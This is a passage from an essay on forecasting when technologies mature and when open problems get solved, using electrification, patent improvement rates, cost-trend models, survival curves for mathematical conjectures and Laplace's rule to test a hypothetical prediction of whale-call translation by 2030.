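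This is a strong argument against the view that AI will take decades to come into wide use. It also addresses some of the other delays. A firm that rents AI by the month doesn't have to scrap a building first, and it gains less by waiting for prices to fall, because it can start now and pay less once they do.

But the reply does little to show that firms will reorganise their work any faster. More than half of American factory power was already electric in 1919, but most of the productivity surge was still to come because many of the motors were turning the old shafts. Counts of AI users also reveal little about how work is organised. Someone who asks ChatGPT for one recipe a week is a weekly user, and a firm can truthfully report using AI if one employee drafts letters with it. To judge whether AI is past its group-drive stage, we would need to know how many firms have changed their procedures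 because of it and how much their costs have fallen.

Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that AI will transform the economy slowly, even if their critics are right that it is spreading at record speed. We can't tell from the history of electrification how long the reorganisation will take this time, because AI could help with some of the work of rewriting procedures and training staff, whereas electric motors couldn't help plan a factory.

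### From spreading a technology to solving a problem

All of this evidence is about technologies that already worked. Watt had a working engine in 1769, and the 80 years that Crafts counts came afterwards. Dana's prediction about whale calls would come true with the first good translation, even if only one research group ever used it. Thousands of firms wouldn't have to rebuild their offices first, so the long delays for steam and electricity are weak evidence that she is decades too early. The delays matter far more to a prediction that AI will transform an entire industry by 2030, although three famous successes are a very small reference class even for that.

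Steamships are closer to Dana's case, because for decades steam couldn't do the job at all on the longest routes. A ship first crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam power in 1838. Ships' engines then burned about 10 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, and on a longer voyage the coal left too little room for cargo. Engineers had halved that rate by the early 1850s and halved it again by 1870. Crafts puts the limit for a profitable voyage in 1870 at about 3,500 miles. Steamships couldn't sail profitably from Britain to the Far East and California until the 1890s, after cheap, high-quality steel had made hulls lighter.

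A shipowner who saw the Atlantic crossing and predicted steam freight to China would have been right, but he might have had to wait more than fifty years. His one advantage over Dana was that he could estimate how much his engines had to improve, because he knew the distance to China and how much coal they burned. He couldn't have known how long the improvements would take, or that steam freight to China would also depend on steel.

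## Improvement rates and forecast accuracy across many technologies

Historians study steam, electricity and computing because these three technologies changed the world. Price records and patents cover hundreds of others, including some that barely improved in decades. Researchers have used these records to work out how fast technologies usually improve and how well a technology's past progress predicts its future.

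### How fast most technologies improve

Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee sorted 97 per cent of American patents into 1,757 domains and predicted how fast each one improves. They define a domain as a set of inventions that do the same job using the same branch of knowledge. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports that their rates range from 2 per cent a year for mechanical hair and wrinkle removal to 216 per cent for a type of information-exchange system. More than 80 per cent of the domains improve by less than 25 per cent a year. Robotics, at 18.5 per cent, is slightly slower than the average of 19 per cent given in a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021).

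Differences like these matter enormously for dates. As compound growth, the rates work out as follows:

| Yearly improvement | Twice as good after | Ten times as good after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent (hair and wrinkle removal) | 35 years | 116 years |
| 19 per cent (the average) | 4 years | 13 years |
| 42 per cent (computer chips) | 2 years | 7 years |
| 216 per cent (the fastest domain) | 7 months | 2 years |

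The chip rate comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. MIT News also gives the rate as 36.5 per cent, but doubling every two years is about 41 per cent a year. Magee says the domains that improve faster than chips are mostly software and algorithms.

Dana's source domain, AI that works with text, is also software, and she noticed it because it was improving so quickly. She chose whale calls for a different reason, so she can't assume that they belong to the fast minority too. If she knew only that a target domain was one of the 1,757, she should give it less than a one in five chance of improving by 25 per cent a year or more. She does know more, since a translation model would itself be software. But the project also needs underwater microphones and the tags that biologists attach to whales, which belong to other domains.

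Almost all of the 1,757 rates are predictions. In 2003 Magee began measuring how fast technologies improve, one at a time. According to MIT News, he chose a suitable measure for each, such as a product's price or production speed, and calculated the rate from past data. Researchers had measured rates this way for only 30 domains, which contain less than 15 per cent of American patents.

For the rest, the team relied on the network formed by patents citing earlier patents. A patent's centrality measures how important its position in that network is. In the measured domains, technologies whose patents cited very central patents tended to improve faster. In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee found that centrality accounted for 64 per cent of the variance in improvement rates. Singh and his co-authors then calculated the average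 centrality for every domain and used this relationship to predict each domain's improvement rate. The number of patents in a domain was not a strong indicator of how fast it improved, so many inventors entering a field is not much evidence that it is improving quickly.

They suggest two reasons why centrality might predict how fast a technology improves. A domain that builds on central patents may benefit from advances in many other technologies. Or inventors in other domains may use, and therefore cite, technologies that are already improving fast, so the fast improvement would lead to the centrality. Only the first explanation would give Dana a reason to expect whale research to speed up because it uses AI.

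The highest predictions are the hardest to check. Singh says that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured long-term performance in software, where most of the fastest domains are. The 216 per cent prediction is therefore an extrapolation from 30 measured domains to one that may be quite unlike them. Supply Side Liberal recommends treating the rates cautiously and testing them later by measuring a random sample of domains. Until then, the general pattern of many slow domains and a few fast ones is easier to trust than the rate for any single domain.

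### Extending a trend within one technology

Even an accurate rate of improvement helps predict a date only if the rate continues. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested whether past rates continued, using the costs of technologies ranging from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene, milk and Japanese beer. Their costs had followed very different paths. In 2013 dollars, the cost of solar panels fell from about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 to 82 cents in 2013. The price of coal, adjusted for inflation, had gone up and down for 150 years with no long-term trend, while nuclear power had become two or three times more expensive.

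Farmer and Lafond model technological progress as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by its average rate, the drift, plus a random shock. The next year's change starts from the new cost. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels 20 per cent more expensive than expected this year, the forecasts for all later years also rise by 20 per cent. A simpler method, extending a line drawn through past costs, would treat the increase as a temporary departure from the line.

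To make a forecast, they start from the latest cost and assume that the average rate of the past m years will continue. For a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error is roughly proportional to

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of the yearly shocks. The τ is there because shocks accumulate. The τ²/m is there because the forecaster has only m years from which to estimate the average rate, and a small mistake in the rate matters more the further ahead she looks. (There is also a factor of (m−1)/(m−3), because she has to estimate K from the same few years.)

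With ten years of data, the term in brackets is 1.1 for a forecast one year ahead, 20 for ten years ahead and 60 for twenty. The typical error is proportional to the square root of this term, so it is about four times as large at ten years as at one, and about seven times as large at twenty.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past data. For each possible starting year, they used only the five most recent yearly changes in cost to forecast up to 20 years ahead, then compared the forecasts with what had happened. This gave them 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They could explain this by assuming that shocks in neighbouring years tend to go the same way. However, they chose the strength of this effect to match the errors, so the good fit that resulted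 is weaker evidence than the growth pattern. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although they had much less data for those longer forecasts.

The price of solar panels fell by about 10 per cent a year over the 33 years of data. At that rate, panels would cost about 15 cents a watt in 2030. The model gives roughly a two in three chance that the price will then be between 5 and 42 cents, and about a 5 per cent chance that it will be higher than in 2013.

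We can use the same model to predict a date. Suppose that solar panels have to fall to a third of their 2013 price to match a rival whose price never changes. At the average rate of decline, they would get there in 2024. But the model gives only a 50 per cent chance that they would be that cheap in 2024, and about 78 per cent even in 2033. This forecast uses a long price record and an exact target, neither of which Dana has.

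Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. These shocks can obscure a steep trend that would otherwise make forecasting easier. DNA sequencing had the fastest average fall in cost in their data, and its yearly shocks were almost as large as the fall itself.

The test probably favors extrapolation in one respect, because it measures errors only for technologies that we already know kept improving. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement over the full record was not statistically significant, including nuclear power, crude oil and American corn. A forecaster in 1960 couldn't have known that nuclear power would be one of them. For several decades, experts underestimated its cost in the United States by a factor of about three.

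Forecasters can also extrapolate with Wright's law, the rule that costs fall as the total amount produced grows. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that their forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. If both methods give the same year, a forecaster should be only slightly more confident than if she had used just one.

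### When neighbouring fields speed up

Farmer and Lafond's results support extending a trend within one technology, as long as the forecaster states the likely error. Dana has to forecast progress in one field from progress in another, and there is good evidence that some progress carries over.

Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation network*, used 1.8 million American patents to map which fields cite which. They built the map from citations from 1975 to 1994, then predicted each field's patenting after 1995 from patenting in the fields it cites (its upstream fields). Upstream patenting explained 55 per cent of the variation between fields in the number of patents from 1995 to 2004.

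That is a large effect, but the number of patents in a field changes slowly and is easy to predict anyway. Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020) make this point in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* and try to predict growth instead, which is much harder. They used nearly ten million American patents from 1836 to 2017, divided into about 650 fields. Fields that cited fast-growing fields in 2000 tended to grow fast over the next ten years. The correlation vanished when they replaced the real links between fields with random ones, so it can't just reflect a general boom in patents. It could still reflect something that linked fields share, such as a source of funding.

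They explain the pattern with a model in which new knowledge in a field depends on research effort and on existing knowledge, both its own and that of the fields it draws on. In their example, two fields each get half of their knowledge from the other. Research effort grows by 2 per cent a year in one and 5 per cent in the other. If the fields were separate, their knowledge would grow at those same rates. Once they are linked, the slow field grows by 2.75 per cent and the fast one by 4.25 per cent. So the slow field benefits from its fast neighbour without catching up, and the fast one loses some speed because it depends on a slow neighbour. (The links that Pichler and colleagues estimate from real patents are stronger than the ones in this example.)

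Their most useful result for a forecaster comes from a test on later data. They fitted the model to patents from 1947 to 2002 and used it to predict each field's yearly patent count from 2003 to 2017. They then compared the model's percentage errors with those of standard forecasts based only on the field's own past. They ran the test twice, once with the actual future growth of the linked fields given to the model and once without it.

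| Effect of adding linked fields | Their future growth known | Not known |
|---|---|---|
| Average reduction in error | 28 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
| Fields with smaller errors on average | 86 per cent | 63 per cent |
| Fields with significantly smaller errors | 69 per cent | 41 per cent |
| Fields with significantly larger errors | 6 per cent | 18 per cent |

The right-hand column reflects a real forecaster's situation. A 20-point reduction could mean that the error falls from 70 to 50 per cent, which is a worthwhile improvement. But including the neighbours made the forecasts significantly worse in nearly one field in five.

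These effects support Dana's weaker claim, that fast progress in AI makes progress in linked fields more likely. They can't support a date for a translation, because they predict how many patents a field will produce, and a field can produce thousands without solving its most famous problem. Pichler and colleagues leave the question of how patenting leads to lower costs to future research, and their model doesn't include the emergence of breakthrough technologies. In a column for VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research, Acemoglu and his co-authors also leave open whether large leaps behave like the advances they studied, and translating whale calls would be a large leap.

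How closely the two fields are linked also matters. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the spillovers as "localized and not universal", with advances often helping nearby fields but rarely very distant ones. Dana could look at how much of the recent work on whale calls builds on AI research. That would be better evidence of a link than AI's usefulness in many other areas.

Even when a field has strong links to others, it usually depends most on its own research. Using yearly growth rates, Pichler and colleagues found only five of about 650 fields in which research in some other field mattered more. All five, which include multipurpose hand tools and emergency circuit protection, relied heavily on patents in medical diagnosis and surgery, a link that would be hard to guess from the fields' names.

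*A new mapping of technological interdependence* (Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini, 2023) analysed the text of 6.5 million American patents granted between 1976 and 2021. A field benefited fairly quickly when neighbouring fields became more innovative. The benefit came later but lasted longer when the field's links to other fields became stronger. A better AI model might therefore help whale researchers soon if they already use AI, but the benefits could take longer to appear if they are only starting to work with AI researchers.

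### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

Dana claims that something new will exist by a certain year, which is not quite the same as a claim about falling costs or patent counts. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published a hundred predictions of this kind in *The Year 2000*, listing innovations they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

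After the deadline, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed how the predictions had turned out. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the method. Eight experts independently rated each forecast on a scale where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, 3 meant a prediction that might still come true, and 5 meant a prediction that made the experts wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

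About 45 per cent of the forecasts passed. The best-rated included business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to people's homes and many applications for lasers. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

The pass mark was fairly strict. A forecast failed if seven judges gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, for an average of 2.125. The judges also differed greatly over how many of the predictions had come true, partly because some predictions were vague. "New techniques for keeping physically fit" was among those they disagreed about most. The 45 per cent figure is therefore rough, and a different panel could easily have arrived at another.

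It is also hard to say how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely before 2000, and added, "We would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates." Muehlhauser points out that they may have expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to happen, or they may have meant that 90 to 95 of them each had a great likelihood of happening, which he suggests could be anything from 65 to 90 per cent. The book also says that it isn't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, although Muehlhauser finds hundreds of statements in it that read like predictions.

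He leans towards the more confident reading because the book also lists 25 innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought substantially less likely. They described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17 and 83 per cent. If everything on the main list was more likely than everything on this one, each of the hundred forecasts must have had a probability above 83 per cent.

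This is a reasonable inference, but Kahn and Wiener might have thought a forecast near the bottom of the main list no more likely than one near the top of the other. The exact reading hardly changes the verdict, because even if each forecast had only a 65 per cent chance, about 65 of the hundred should have come true. For comparison, Muehlhauser cites a review in which untrained people who were 90 per cent sure of their answers to general-knowledge questions were right 70 to 80 per cent of the time. He also notes that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same hundred innovations, so we can't tell whether Kahn and Wiener did better or worse than their contemporaries would have.

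### Why the computing forecasts did better

Albright divided the forecasts into nine fields: infrastructure and transport, health, materials, defence, computers and communication, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, the environment, and lifestyle. The judges rated about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication as correct, and no more than half in any other field. The overall figure of 45 per cent includes computers and communication, so the other eight fields together must have had a lower share correct.

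Albright thinks the computing forecasts did better because computing's capabilities were already rising and its costs already falling in 1967, and both trends continued. He recommends looking for similar trends when making forecasts today. This fits well with Farmer and Lafond's results, and it would help someone predict the future of computing from its past. Kahn and Wiener could also have used the trends to predict some applications that needed cheap computers, such as automated banking, but not human hibernation, which cheaper computers did not bring any closer.

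In a 1998 article, *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay looked back at the Hudson Institute's predictions after finding an old copy. The institute had correctly predicted fax machines, pagers and instant credit checks, but it expected people to use terminals connected to a giant central computer rather than personal computers. Very few of the innovations it predicted outside electronics had happened. Those that had not included commuting by personal flying platform, undersea colonies and artificial moons to light cities. Kay suggested that electronics, an extraordinary sector, may have misled people into exaggerating how fast the world in general was changing.

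This is close to the timing inference, with electronics as the source domain and everything else as the target. Kay also relied on productivity growth, which he said had been slower since 1970 than in the previous 25 years. That part of his argument soon became outdated, because American productivity growth had risen from about 1996. His comparison between the sectors doesn't depend on that claim.

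Kay's transport example is also a problem for Albright's advice. In 1939 travellers normally crossed the Atlantic by ocean liner, and by 1969 a jet took six hours. Someone who extended that trend would have expected a far faster crossing by 1999, but it still took about six hours. Kay says that projecting past progress forward from 1966 would also have greatly overestimated the change in materials, medicines and everyday life. A trend within the target domain is much better evidence than a trend in another domain, but it can still stop.

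Some of the other failed forecasts were only late. The Hudson Institute expected effective weight control and battery-powered cars by 2000, and Kay could fairly count both as failures in 1998. Effective weight-loss drugs and electric cars are now common, but human hibernation still isn't possible. In 2000, the judges could have rated all three "not yet" without knowing which would take another twenty years and which much longer.

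## How long unsolved problems stay unsolved

In 2000, nobody could tell from a prediction's lateness how much longer it would take to come true. But we can estimate how long problems of a given kind usually stay unsolved by recording how long many past ones took to solve. Mathematics has the best records because mathematicians state conjectures (claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved) exactly, often in dated publications, and usually agree on when someone has settled them.

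The time that mathematical problems stay unsolved varies widely. According to Trefethen's *Reflections on the Millennium Problems* (2026), Fermat's Last Theorem took 357 years to prove, from 1637 to 1994, and the Poincaré conjecture took 98, from 1904 to 2002. The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, dates from 1849 at the latest and was still open in August 2026.

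### Three estimates

In December 2010, New Scientist magazine published a forecast by Arbesman and Courtland for P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. The problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. For example, it's easy to check that a delivery route visits every address and is under 500 miles, but nobody knows a reliably fast way to find such a route. Arbesman and Courtland looked at how long 18 mathematical problems had taken to solve and estimated a roughly 50 per cent chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024.

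Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, repeated the exercise with a longer list. They started from about 160 conjectures on Wikipedia and dropped 16 whose dates they couldn't establish. Mathematicians had settled 60 of the remaining 144 by January 2012. Hisano and Sornette could not reject the hypothesis that open conjectures have a constant hazard rate of 0.01 a year, which would mean an average wait of 100 years.

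The research group AI Impacts compiled a list of mathematical conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated it in 2020. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the data closely fit a half-life of 117 years, the time mathematicians take to settle half of the conjectures.

A mean of 100 years and a half-life of 117 sound similar, but they measure different things. With a constant hazard rate, the half-life is only about 69 per cent of the mean, because a few problems that last for centuries raise the mean. Putting both estimates into the same terms shows how far apart they are:

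| | Hisano and Sornette | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate per year | 0.01 | 0.0059 |
| Half-life | 69 years | 117 years |
| Mean wait | 100 years | 169 years |
| Chance of a solution within 5 years | 4.9 per cent | 2.9 per cent |
| Chance of a solution within 50 years | 39 per cent | 26 per cent |

Even someone who knew the hazard rate exactly would struggle to predict when a particular problem will be solved. At a constant rate of 0.01 per year, mathematicians would settle a tenth of conjectures within 11 years, while another tenth would still be open after 230 years. About one in 36 would stay open as long as Fermat's Last Theorem did.

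### Counting the problems that are still open

A reader complained on New Scientist's website that Arbesman and Courtland had looked only at solved problems. A list of solved problems leaves out the ones that are taking longest. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) includes a table of conjectures that mathematicians have proved since 1960. The first four took 60, 78, 8 and 24 years, an average of 42.5. That average would be a poor forecast for a conjecture that is open today, which may never be proved.

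AI Impacts included the open conjectures by using a survival curve, which shows the fraction of problems still unsolved at each age. Medical researchers use the same method to study how long patients live when some outlive the study. In an invented example with four conjectures, mathematicians solved one after 10 years and another after 40, and the other two are still open after 20 and 60 years.

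The curve starts at 100 per cent. At 10 years, one of the four conjectures is solved, so the curve drops to 75 per cent. At 20 years, the younger open conjecture leaves the calculation because nobody knows what will happen to it after that age. The curve stays at 75 per cent, since that conjecture hasn't been solved. At 40 years, one of the two remaining conjectures is solved, so the curve halves to 37.5 per cent. The estimate is therefore that 37.5 per cent of such conjectures stay unsolved for more than 40 years. An estimate based only on the two solved conjectures would have been zero.

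The calculation works if the conjectures that leave it are as hard as the others that have reached the same age. This assumption is fairly reasonable here, because an open conjecture leaves only when its record reaches the present day. It would be wrong if mathematicians now pose much harder or much easier conjectures than they used to.

### What the lists leave out

A survival curve can only include the conjectures on its list. Wikipedia's editors list notable ones, and a conjecture often becomes notable because people have failed to prove it for a long time. If mathematicians pose a hundred conjectures and settle 80 of them within five years, the other 20 are much more likely to become famous. Hisano and Sornette think their list is probably missing many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to settle. Leaving these out makes the typical wait look too long.

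If nobody has spent more than an afternoon on a conjecture, the fact that it has been open for thirty years is very weak evidence that it is hard. Most conjectures are not famous, and most of those in *OEIS Open* (2026) have probably had little attention. The paper collects open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work on number sequences, to test language models on them. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37 per cent of them, and for 47 per cent the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence gives no links or references.

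Forgotten failures bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Bergal suggests that people are more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it. A question that mathematicians posed in 1800 and lost interest in after making no progress is probably missing from Wikipedia, so the old conjectures that remain will make the typical wait look too short. She also thinks people may be especially likely to remember conjectures solved very recently. Nobody has measured these biases, so we can't tell whether they cancel out.

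In 2011, Bolton objected in New Scientist that Arbesman and Courtland's method assumes that mathematicians solve problems at the same pace in every period, although there are now far more mathematicians, with computers and more earlier work to build on. If this has raised the hazard rate, the average rate over the past few centuries will be too low for today. But Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures on their list had also grown, by about 2 per cent a year. This is close to the growth of the world's population, their rough stand-in for the number of mathematicians. So the typical conjecture may get no more attention than it used to, even if the famous ones do.

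This growth makes long waits hard to study. At 2 per cent a year, the number of new conjectures triples every 55 years, so about two thirds of all conjectures are less than 55 years old and only about 2 per cent are more than 200. Even if most conjectures took 200 years to resolve, very few would be old enough for anyone to have observed a wait that long.

To allow for this, Hisano and Sornette simulated lists of conjectures that grew at the same pace, gave each conjecture a random wait, and looked for the hazard rate that best reproduced the real list. They first removed waits of less than 20 years because too many of these seemed to be missing, so their rate of 0.01 is a poor guide to a conjecture's first two decades. Three other patterns of waiting times, in which the hazard rate changes with a conjecture's age, fitted about as well. Hisano and Sornette chose the constant rate because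 it was the simplest, and they say the data are too limited for a meaningful conclusion.

### The forecast for P versus NP

They still offered a best guess of 41 per cent for a solution to P versus NP by 2024. They say the calculation combines the 0.01 hazard rate with growth in the number of mathematicians. But the constant rate alone gives the same answer if we count from 1971, when Stephen Cook stated the problem precisely. From 1971 to 2024 is 53 years, and 1 − exp(−0.53) is 41 per cent.

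Somebody in 1971 should have given a 41 per cent chance of a solution by 2024. By 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 years, so only the remaining 12 years counted, and 1 − exp(−0.12) is about 11 per cent. (Both percentages are calculated here from the constant rate; Hisano and Sornette don't show their own working.) Using 41 per cent in 2012 is like telling a 70-year-old that she has the same chance of dying by 80 as a newborn baby. If the hazard rate rose with the number of mathematicians, both percentages would be higher.

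P versus NP is still unsolved. In December 2026, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* noted that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved, and that recent AI results on related problems didn't settle it. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists, advises readers not to expect AI to solve it soon. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report rumours of breakthroughs, but these are unpublished and so can't be checked.

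We can't learn much about the forecasts from this one outcome, because even problems with a 50 per cent chance of being solved stay open half the time.

### Laplace's rule of succession

A forecaster without a list of similar problems can still use the problem's age. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. After N sunrises in a row, the chance of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2).

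For an open problem, the run consists of years without a solution. If nobody has solved it in n years, the chance that somebody will solve it next year is 1/(n + 2). For a problem that has been open for 50 years, that is 1 in 52. If it stays open, the chance for the year after is 1 in 53, and so on. The chance that it stays open for all five of the next years is

51/52 × 52/53 × 53/54 × 54/55 × 55/56 = 51/56

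or 91.1 per cent. The chance of a solution within five years is therefore 8.9 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent at a constant hazard rate of 0.01.

Under Laplace's rule, the yearly chance of a solution falls as a problem gets older. This makes sense if we don't know how hard the problem is, because people tend to solve the easy ones first. Imagine 50 easy problems, each with a 10 per cent chance of being solved in a given year, and 50 hard ones, each with a 1 per cent chance. In the first year, the average chance is 5.5 per cent. After 30 years, about 37 of the hard problems are still open but only about two of the easy ones, and the average has fallen to about 1.5 per cent, although no problem has become harder.

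Lipton (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. If you encounter a problem at a random time while it is open, there is a 75 per cent chance that it is not yet in the last quarter of its time open. So a problem that has been open for t years has a 75 per cent chance of staying open for at least another t/3. For an 87-year-old problem, that is a 75 per cent chance of at least 29 more years, and the constant rate gives almost the same chance. The two methods increasingly disagree for older problems, because the constant rate doesn't depend on a problem's age.

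Lipton dates P versus NP to a letter that Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956, which made the problem 63 years old in 2019. Assuming that 2019 was a random moment in the problem's life, his argument gives an even chance of a solution between 2040 and 2208. But he admits that he first heard of the problem within months of Cook's 1971 paper. If he had made the same assumption then, he would have expected a solution within a few years. People often hear about a problem because it's new, so the argument can fail badly for young problems.

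Laplace's rule has the same weakness. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Davidson points out that the rule gives any project a 50 per cent chance of success in its first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. The result also depends on the unit of time. The ten-year chance is 83 per cent if we count in two-year steps and 99 per cent if we count in months. The choice of unit matters much less for old problems. For the problem that has been open for 50 years, counting in months changes the five-year chance only from 8.9 to 9.1 per cent.

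### A test on 206 conjectures

*An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs* (Sempere, 2023) applies the rule to 206 open conjectures from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in mathematics. Sempere found or estimated the year each conjecture was posed and calculated its chance of being solved from its age alone. He then simulated how many of the conjectures would be solved in total. The 90 per cent intervals were 6 to 16 within three years, 11 to 24 within five and 23 to 40 within ten.

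This is a much better test than waiting for P versus NP, because it uses many problems and he published the forecasts in advance. But three years may be too short to distinguish the rule from competing methods. At a constant hazard rate of 0.01, we would expect about six solutions in three years, and anything from two to ten would be unsurprising. A count of eight would fit both methods. After ten years, we would expect about 20 solutions at the constant rate and about 12 at the AI Impacts rate, so the methods should be easier to tell apart. But if one new technique settles several related conjectures at once, the count could fall outside Sempere's range even if the rule is right about each conjecture on average.

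The three years ended in early 2026, but Sempere does not appear to have published a result. He also suggested a quicker test, counting how many problems on Wikipedia's 2015 list mathematicians had solved since, but didn't do it because it would have taken too long. Later counts will no longer test mathematicians working without AI. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that AI has already helped to settle conjectures as old as the Riemann hypothesis of 1859.

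### Choosing a better starting point

Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to keep the sensible part of Laplace's rule, that the yearly chance of success falls after repeated failure, without starting at 50 per cent. In his method, the forecaster chooses the first-year chance by looking at similar projects. He calls the result a semi-informative prior because it uses some information about the kind of problem but none about how close anyone is to solving it.

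In the version he mostly uses, a starting chance of 1/N falls to 1/(N + n) after n years of failure. Laplace's rule is the special case in which N is 2. A project that starts at 1/N has an even chance of success within N − 1 years, so we can match the AI Impacts half-life of 117 years by starting at 1/118. The chance that somebody solves a problem in the next five years is then:

| Years already open | Laplace's rule | Starting chance of 1/118 | Constant rate of 0.01 |
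|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 per cent | 3.8 per cent | 4.9 per cent |
| 50 | 8.9 per cent | 2.9 per cent | 4.9 per cent |
| 100 | 4.7 per cent | 2.3 per cent | 4.9 per cent |
| 200 | 2.4 per cent | 1.6 per cent | 4.9 per cent |

The choice of method matters most for young problems. A decade of failure is strong evidence against a project we expected to succeed immediately, but very weak evidence against one we expected to take a century.

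The forecaster must also decide how quickly her estimate should fall after each failure, what to count as one attempt, and when serious work began. Davidson found that the starting chance usually matters most. He applied the method to artificial general intelligence, a program that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. Counting each year since 1956 as one attempt, he got a 12 per cent chance of such a program by 2036 if the starting chance was 1/50, but only about 0.5 per cent if it was 1/3000. His central estimate, which also allowed for growth in researchers and computing power, was about 8 per cent. He deliberately left out how capable AI systems had become, so a forecaster should treat these figures as a starting point and adjust them for that evidence.

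He used four reference classes to choose the starting chance. Mathematical conjectures had the best data and gave a chance of about 1/170, but he considered them the least informative class because proving a conjecture is unlike building a machine. He thought the most relevant class was ambitious technologies that an established scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 past examples, with a median time of 75 years. All 11 had succeeded, so he allowed for the missing failures and suggested 1/300 as a cautious estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one.

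Those two estimates differ by a factor of six, and he thinks a reasonable person's figures could be higher or lower than his by a factor of three or more. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong discussion of the method, objects that research doesn't have a clear "first trial". That is fair for most research, but the forecaster can try several starting dates and see whether the answer changes much. For P versus NP, Laplace's rule now gives about an 8 per cent chance of a solution within five years if the count starts in 1971, and just under 7 per cent if it starts in 1956.

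### From a discovery to a treatment

*Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis et al., 2008) traced 32 treatments that had been the subject of very highly cited clinical studies back to their first descriptions in a journal or patent. The median time from that description to the first highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half of the treatments took between 14 and 44 years.

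Morris, Wooding and Grant reviewed estimates of how long medical research takes to reach practice in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (2011). Several studies had found an average of about 17 years, but they measured from different starting points to different endpoints. One might begin with a laboratory discovery and another with a published trial, so their agreement is weaker evidence for that figure than it appears.

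The 32 treatments, like Arbesman and Courtland's 18 problems, are all successes. Suppose 100 discoveries look promising and ten become treatments, after a median of 24 years. A new promising discovery then has only about a 5 per cent chance of becoming a treatment within 24 years, because 90 of the 100 never do and half of the other ten take longer.

### Which past cases suit an AI problem?

The data on conjectures are most useful for problems that are stated exactly and can be solved by thought and calculation alone. Few practical uses of AI are like that. If a company has an AI system that detects a disease from blood samples and wants to know when hospitals will use it, the medical delays are a much better guide, since the remaining work is mostly testing and persuading doctors. The medical delays would be a poor guide to when somebody will first build such a system.

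Dana's whale translation doesn't fit either class well. Nobody has stated precisely what would count as success, and there is no working translator waiting for approval. Davidson's ambitious technologies are probably the closest match, but people had good reason to think most of those were possible, whereas whale calls may not contain anything to translate.

She can still see what each class would imply. If serious work on translating whales began ten years ago (an easily disputed date), the chance of success in the four years to 2030 is about 27 per cent under Laplace's rule. It's about 6 per cent with Davidson's optimistic starting chance, 1 per cent with his cautious one and 4 per cent at the constant rate for conjectures. The 27 per cent is high mostly because Laplace's rule assumes the project had an even chance of success in its first year, which nobody would believe about whales.

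These figures don't include any effect of AI. For Dana to be 95 per cent sure of a translation by 2030, the chance of success in each of the four years must still be about 53 per cent, if there is no translation before then. If the chance without AI is 1 per cent a year, as it may be for famous conjectures, AI would have to make success about 53 times as likely each year.

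## Open mathematics problems since AI began solving them

The two hazard rates measured for conjectures, 0.01 and 0.0059 a year, come from lists compiled before language models could do research mathematics. Since then, AI systems have settled many open problems in little more than a year. This is close to a natural experiment on how a new technology changes a base rate.

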